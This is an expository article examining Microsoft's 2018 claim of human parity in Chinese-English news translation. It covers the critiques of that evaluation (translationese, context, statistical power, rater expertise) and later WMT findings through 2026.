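The table also shows how much the result depends on which human translation the systems are compared with. The original WMT reference, also translated by humans, scored almost seven points below Combo-6. Slator, a translation industry trade publication, pointed out that Sogou's 2017 system tied with that reference. By the same definition, Sogou had therefore already reached human parity, though against a worse translation. Microsoft deserves credit for commissioning a better translation instead of basing its claim on beating the old one.

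The individual campaigns are less flattering to Combo-6 than the main table:

| Campaign | Reference-HT, z | Combo-6, z |
|---|---|---|
| Sample 1, first round | 0.186 | 0.256 |
| Sample 1, second round | 0.233 | 0.225 |
| Sample 1, third round | 0.240 | 0.229 |
| Sample 2 | 0.212 | 0.177 |
| Sample 3 | 0.251 | 0.147 |
| Sample 4 | 0.254 | 0.179 |

The human translation scored higher in five of the six campaigns, and on all three of the fresh samples, but none of these differences was significant by itself. Hassan and colleagues chose not to pool the samples because this might upset the standardisation of the scores, so the paper has no overall test of whether people were slightly better. When defining parity, they had mentioned a paired test, which compares the scores of two translations of the same sentence, but they used a rank-sum test, which ignores the pairing. A rank-sum test is usually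 worse at detecting a small difference when some sentences are much harder than others.

### Safeguards and open data

In other respects the evaluation was unusually careful. Raters occasionally got a deliberately damaged translation, and Hassan and colleagues threw out the ratings of anyone who failed to mark it down. They tested three combined systems in case one had been lucky, and all three tied with Reference-HT in every campaign. The developers never saw the new human translations. Christian Federmann, the co-author who helped build the rating software and run WMT's evaluations, had no part in building the translation systems. The raters didn't have to guess which translations were human. Menezes explained that small giveaways, such as a habit of capitalisation, might have made that too easy.

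Microsoft also published the evidence as *Translator Human Parity Data* (2018). The files include the two new human translations, the output of the three combined systems, and every individual rating, with an anonymous rater number and start and end times. Anyone could recompute the clusters or have other people rate the same sentences. Critics who later re-examined the evaluation acknowledged in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) that it had followed the best practice of its time.

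### The errors that remained

Hassan and colleagues claimed parity for one test set, measured against one set of human translations. They did not assume that the result would carry over to other subjects or languages, especially where training data is scarce. They also said that parity did not mean the machine was perfect or better than people.

They also checked 500 of Combo-6's sentences for errors. Of these, 7.64% had wrong words, 6.33% had bad grammar, 5.46% had missing words, and 4.38% had mistakes in names, such as those of people and places. Other types of error each affected under 1%. The percentages only work out to whole sentences if the total was 458, so some of the 500 were probably dropped. At most about a quarter of the sentences had an error, and fewer if some had more than one type. The paper has no such count for Reference-HT, so this share can't be compared with one for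 human translations.

### What Microsoft told the public

The main announcement, on 14 March 2018, was fairly close to the paper in its claims. Microsoft wrote that its researchers believed they had built the first system to translate "sentences of news articles" from Chinese to English as well as a person. Zhou cautioned that many challenges remained, such as testing the system on real-time news. Tie-Yan Liu, who led the machine learning team in Beijing, said nobody knew whether machines would ever translate any text in any language pair as well as a human translator.

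Some details were exaggerated in the retelling, though. The paper's "bilingual crowd workers" became "bilingual language consultants", and the deliberation network, which makes two passes, was described as translating a sentence "over and over".

*Neural Machine Translation reaches historic milestone* (2018), a shorter post on Microsoft's translation blog, opened by describing a system that translates "with the same accuracy as a human from Chinese to English". It mentioned news only in the next paragraph. In a later article about human-centred AI, Microsoft called the translation "indistinguishable from a human's", in a sentence that doesn't mention news.

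The public couldn't try the full system. The online demonstration used only some of the new methods, and the ordinary Microsoft Translator used none of the latest ones. A version of Translator from five months earlier was in the bottom cluster of Microsoft's own table. Combo-6 needed too much computation to run in real time. In June 2019 Microsoft released smaller networks, trained to imitate large ones, that it said had "most of the goodness" of the research system.

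Menezes had said in his podcast that he didn't want to "oversell" the result. Huang went further a year later, telling Microsoft Research that the system was "better than professional people on the same task", which the paper never claimed. But in the same answer he insisted that parity held sentence by sentence, a condition the headlines had left out, and said that people who translate with the whole paragraph in front of them "do a better job".

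## Did the claim of human parity in translation hold up?

Huang's condition that parity held sentence by sentence proved very important. Two groups of researchers showed Microsoft's published translations to new raters before the end of 2018, and a third group did so in 2019. All three found the human translation better than Combo-6 on news first written in Chinese when raters could take the surrounding text into account. The claim therefore did not hold up. But the human lead was small, each re-evaluation had faults, and on whole articles a second professional translation had no significant lead over the machine in accuracy.

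### Chinese text that began as English

In the half of the test set that came from English news, Combo-6 was in effect translating the text back into its original language. Translated text, known as translationese, tends to be simpler than text first written in the same language. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) measured this in *Attaining the Unattainable?* by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words. The ratio was 13% higher in the half that was originally Chinese. They suspected that the other half was too easy for the machine.

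To find out, they showed five raters three translations of each sentence side by side (Reference-HT, Combo-6 and Google's) and asked them to rank the three, with ties allowed. The raters went through 49 articles in order and could also see the Chinese sentences just before and after. Toral and colleagues turned the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a method for rating players from the results of their matches. Only the differences between the scores mean anything:

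| Source text | Reference-HT | Combo-6 | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| First written in Chinese | 1.939 | 1.199 | −3.144 |
| Translated from English | 0.772 | 1.059 | −1.832 |

The human lead on original Chinese is statistically significant, but Combo-6's lead on translated text is not. The translated sentences came from only eight articles, so one or two unusual articles could have substantially affected that result.

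Microsoft's own ratings show the same pattern. Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019), in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, split the scores behind the headline result by original language:

| Source text | Distinct sentences | Reference-HT | Combo-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First written in Chinese | 92 | 67.1 | 64.3 |
| Translated from English | 89 | 70.0 | 73.8 |
| Both | 181 | 68.5 | 69.0 |

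The tie is the average of a human lead and a machine lead that happen to cancel out. Toral and colleagues analysed all of Microsoft's ratings with a statistical model that allowed for sentence length, harsh raters and hard sentences. For text originally written in Chinese, the model put the human translation about five points ahead. The p-value was .06 when the model covered both halves of the test set, and below .05 when it covered only the Chinese half. This evidence is borderline, but it comes from Microsoft's own raters.

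One headline shows how the human translation could go wrong in the half that was originally English. The original was "An open, industrial loft in DTLA gets a cozy makeover" (DTLA is downtown Los Angeles). WMT's translator turned this into clumsy Chinese, which Microsoft's translator rendered as "A comfortable makeover was provided to the open factory building design of DTLA". Combo-6 produced "DTLA's open-plan factory loft has undergone a comfortable makeover", which both professional translators among the raters preferred. From examples like this, Toral and colleagues guessed that Microsoft's vendor had used inexperienced translators or lightly corrected machine output. Their guess is hard to judge because all the examples they print come from the translated half, where the Chinese was already poor.

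WMT had mixed original and translated text for years so that it could use one test set in both directions. This became a serious problem when machines were compared with human translators, but it had done limited harm when they were compared only with each other. Graham and colleagues found that 28 of 30 Chinese–English systems at WMT in 2017 and 2018 scored higher on the translated half, but the gaps between systems stayed much the same in human evaluations.

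### Single sentences and whole articles

Translationese can't be the whole explanation, because Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, excluded it by using only articles first written in Chinese and still found no significant human lead on single sentences. They hired professional translators with an average of 13.7 years of experience to compare Reference-HT with Combo-6. Four judged which version better conveyed the meaning of the Chinese (adequacy), and another four, who saw only the English, judged which was better English (fluency). Each translator rated some isolated sentences and some whole articles. To catch careless raters, they scrambled the words of one version in a few of the items.

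| Raters' preference | Reference-HT | Tie | Combo-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, single sentences | 41% | 9% | 50% |
| Adequacy, whole articles | 52% | 11% | 37% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 51% | 17% | 32% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 50% | 29% | 22% |

Raters judging the adequacy of single sentences slightly preferred the machine translation, though not significantly (p = .244). They significantly preferred the human translation when judging whole articles.

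An article about a new phone app shows why. The human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. Combo-6, which translated each sentence separately, called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Someone who sees only one of these sentences may accept the name, but a reader of the whole article will wonder whether the names refer to different apps. In another article, a "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence became a "Python Cultural Festival" in the next.

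Fluency is a separate problem for the parity claim. Raters found the human English more fluent even when they judged single sentences, and Microsoft had not asked its raters about fluency. This surprised Läubli and colleagues because fluency was supposed to be the strong point of neural translation. They suggested that the adequacy raters, most of them native speakers of Chinese, may have been more forgiving of English that followed the Chinese closely.

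This evidence is not very strong by itself. Agreement between raters was low, with a kappa of 0.13 to 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Läubli and colleagues also counted every rating as a separate observation, even when two raters had judged the same article, which makes a result look more certain than it is.

### Did the raters need to be professionals?

Microsoft had used bilingual crowd workers, and Toral and colleagues argued that people without training in translation miss subtle errors. Their raters were two professional translators and three language-technology researchers who were native speakers of Chinese. On text originally written in Chinese, the professionals scored Reference-HT at 2.247 and Combo-6 at 1.197. The researchers scored them at 1.324 and 0.940, a difference that was not statistically significant. The professionals also agreed with each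 other more than the researchers did, with a kappa of 0.254 against 0.130.

Comparing two people with three can't establish much about either profession, especially as one of the researchers rated only 18 of the 49 articles. Expertise probably helps, but context seems to matter more. Läubli's professionals could not tell the two translations apart when they saw isolated sentences, while the crowd workers in Graham's later test did so when they saw the sentences in order.

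### How many sentences are enough?

The number of sentences was a fault that both 2018 critiques had missed. Microsoft reported at least 1,827 ratings for each translation in its main comparison. Graham and colleagues found that this included quality-control items and that the remaining 1,629 or so covered only 181 distinct sentences, each rated nine times. Nine ratings give a reliable score for a sentence, but they provide no information about the sentences that nobody rated. (The 181 are the sample behind the headline table and do not include Microsoft's three fresh samples.)

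What matters here is statistical power, the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. On the 92 sentences first written in Chinese, the human translation scored higher on 51 and Combo-6 on 41, as can be calculated from the proportions in Graham's paper. Suppose that the true split for Chinese news is about the same, 56 to 44. The chance that Microsoft's type of test would find a significant difference is then:

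| Distinct sentences | Power |
|---|---|
| 55 | 19% |
| 110 | 34% |
| 165 | 47% |
| 385 | 82% |

Researchers usually want power of at least 80%. With 92 sentences, the test would miss a difference of this size more often than not, so a tie would mean very little. Low power is less of a problem for a significant result, because when there is no real difference, a test at the 5% level gives a false positive 5% of the time, whatever the sample size. However, a small sample that does find a difference may well exaggerate its size.

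Graham and colleagues also found faults in the critics' studies. Both groups of critics had used few raters, with low agreement, and had gone back to ranking, which WMT had given up in favour of direct assessment. Graham and colleagues also objected to TrueSkill, which WMT had used to produce a ranking from as few judgements as possible, because it is no substitute for a standard significance test. Läubli's test used only 55 articles, including the scrambled ones. These are fair points, but by the argument about statistical power they weaken the critics' case less than Microsoft's, because the critics found differences.

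They then reran the evaluation using only text first written in Chinese. They kept the sentences in order and had crowd workers score them from 0 to 100. Of the 13,214 ratings, they used the half from workers who passed the quality checks.

| Translation | Average score | Average z | Distinct sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference-HT | 80.3 | 0.143 | 902 |
| Reference-PE (human corrections of Google) | 76.6 | 0.038 | 904 |
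| Combo-6 | 76.5 | 0.036 | 863 |

Reference-HT was significantly better than both others. This is the best single piece of evidence against the parity claim, because the test kept Microsoft's rating method and fixed the main faults in the design. Combo-6 still came close, trailing Reference-HT by only about a tenth of a standard deviation.

The same workers also scored whole articles, where the human lead of 78.9 to 76.0 was not significant. Graham and colleagues declined to call this parity because the test covered only about 110 articles. They also warned against generalizing their main result to machine translation as a whole, since it shows only that this system did not match this human translation on WMT's 2017 news.

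### Which human?

Reference-HT is one vendor's work, and another translator might have done better or worse. Läubli, Toral and four co-authors looked into this in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation*, which also brings together their results from 2018. They ordered a second professional translation from a different vendor, with a final check by a native English speaker, and had professional translators compare this second translation with Combo-6.

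The raters clearly found the new human translation more fluent than the machine's. On adequacy the paper reports no significant difference, although the raters leaned towards the new human translation both on single sentences (46.6% to 34.6%) and on whole articles (50% to 41%). The paper may be too cautious about the single sentences, since the vote was 194 to 144, which would be significant by the simple test it uses elsewhere. In any case, the new human translation was rated well below the first one, Reference-HT, on adequacy, though not on fluency. On whole articles, raters found Reference-HT more adequate 64% of the time and the new translation only 27%.

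A bilingual co-author then checked 150 sentences for errors without knowing which version was which:

| | Reference-HT | Second human translation | Combo-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with any error | 81 | 103 | 118 |
| Error types, added up over all sentences | 129 | 177 | 237 |
| Wrong word | 51 | 52 | 85 |
| Missing content | 22 | 62 | 34 |
| Wrong word order | 1 | 4 | 17 |

The totals in the second row count each type of error once per sentence, so a sentence with three wrong words adds only one. Combo-6 has the most errors overall, but the second human translation left out content in nearly twice as many sentences. The final check seems to have caused these omissions. For example, in a sentence about recent meetings between Apple and the retailer Suning, the polished version reads well but omits that the meetings were recent.

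In Microsoft's own count, at most about a quarter of Combo-6's sentences had errors, compared with 79% here. The new annotator saw the whole article and looked only at text originally written in Chinese, but must also have been much stricter. Because there was only one annotator, the comparison between the columns is more reliable than the absolute numbers. Even the better human translation had errors in more than half of its sentences.

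### Microsoft and its critics

The two sides seem to have been on good terms. Hany Hassan, the lead author of Microsoft's paper, commented on a draft of the critique by Toral and colleagues, who wrote that they could not have done the work without the data Microsoft had released. Huang conceded much of the point about context in his 2019 remark about people who translate with the whole paragraph in view. That remark does not address the criticism about translationese, which also affects single sentences.

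### New rules at WMT

The question of parity also came up at WMT's 2018 conference, where an English–Czech system scored significantly higher than the human reference. The organisers warned against taking this as proof of parity. In 2019 WMT used only text first written in the source language, and raters saw the sentences of each article in order. The same Czech system then scored significantly lower than the human translation. The articles and reference translations had also changed, so the new rules may not fully explain the different result.

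About two thirds of the ratings still came from crowd workers and the rest from machine translation researchers, and raters still could not look ahead to the next sentence. Under these rules, Facebook's system beat the human translation from English to German and tied with it from English to Russian and from German to English. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (Toral, 2020) retested all three results on about 300 sentences each, with 14 raters, eight of them translators.

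From English to German, the translators preferred the human version 36.9% of the time and the machine version 34.9%, so the claim of parity held up, but not the claim that the machine was better. From English to Russian, they significantly preferred the human version, by 42.3% to 34.4%.

German to English is the most instructive case because there were two human translations. Translators rated the machine's version level with one and clearly below the other. WMT had used the weaker human translation as the standard for judging everything else, and the machine's wording happened to be closer to it. The one rater who was not a translator preferred the machine's version to the better human translation by 66% to 19%. Toral raised two questions that statistics can't answer. One was whether a machine should have to match an average translator or, as in chess, a champion. The other was whose opinion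 should count if most users can't see the difference that professionals see.

### Machines and translators today

By 2025 WMT had adopted most of what the critics wanted. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a test made of whole documents, all originally written in the source language and many chosen because they were hard to translate. For most languages, raters, many of them professional translators or linguists, marked each error as minor or major and then gave a score from 0 to 100.

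Machines did far better than Combo-6 had, despite the stricter rules. Human translations reached the top cluster in only 6 of the 15 language pairs that had one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was level with the human translation or ahead of it in 10. Chinese to English was not on the programme, so there is no direct rematch of 2018, but these results give an idea of the range:

| Language pair | Human translation | Best system |
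|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |

The human translation also ranked first for Japanese to Chinese. But for English to Chinese, ten systems scored higher on average than the human translation. Microsoft supplied the raters for that pair, and they agreed with each other only weakly (a correlation of 0.23).

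Here too, the comparison depends on who did the human translation. Different agencies made the translations, and Kocmi and colleagues note that agency work is not necessarily edited as carefully as a published book or a sworn translation. A poor translation may partly explain the low Russian score. For Serbian, a researcher with experience of human translation rechecked 40 documents and suspected that the official raters had undervalued the human version, but still found Gemini clearly better.

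Work from 2026 suggests the same about accuracy. *REBEAL* (2026), which draws on WMT's detailed error annotations from 2022 to 2024, is subtitled "Human References Are No Longer the Best Translation, and Metrics Do Not Notice". *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) found that machine systems now surpass the human reference in accuracy on a sample from WMT's 2024 test. It also found that the systems' ranking depends on the rating method, and that the usual methods are heavily weighted towards accuracy.

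*In the Blind* (2026) reports that WMT's human evaluation in 2026 included about 102,000 rated items from 48 systems. For the related task of predicting those ratings, WMT (2026) no longer offered references that people had written from scratch, only machine translations that people had corrected or a program had selected.

Humans may now compete better with machine translation by correcting machine output than by translating from scratch. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), an AI judge ranked the 2026 translations and gave human corrections of machine output an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry, compared with 13.3 for human translation from scratch. The paper notes that an AI judge may simply favour text that stays close to the structure of the original. But people have also favoured corrected translations in a commercial setting. In *LocQE*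 (2026), annotators checked English–German localisation, the adaptation of products for a local market, and rated the final human-edited version above the machine translation 61% of the time and below it 14% of the time.
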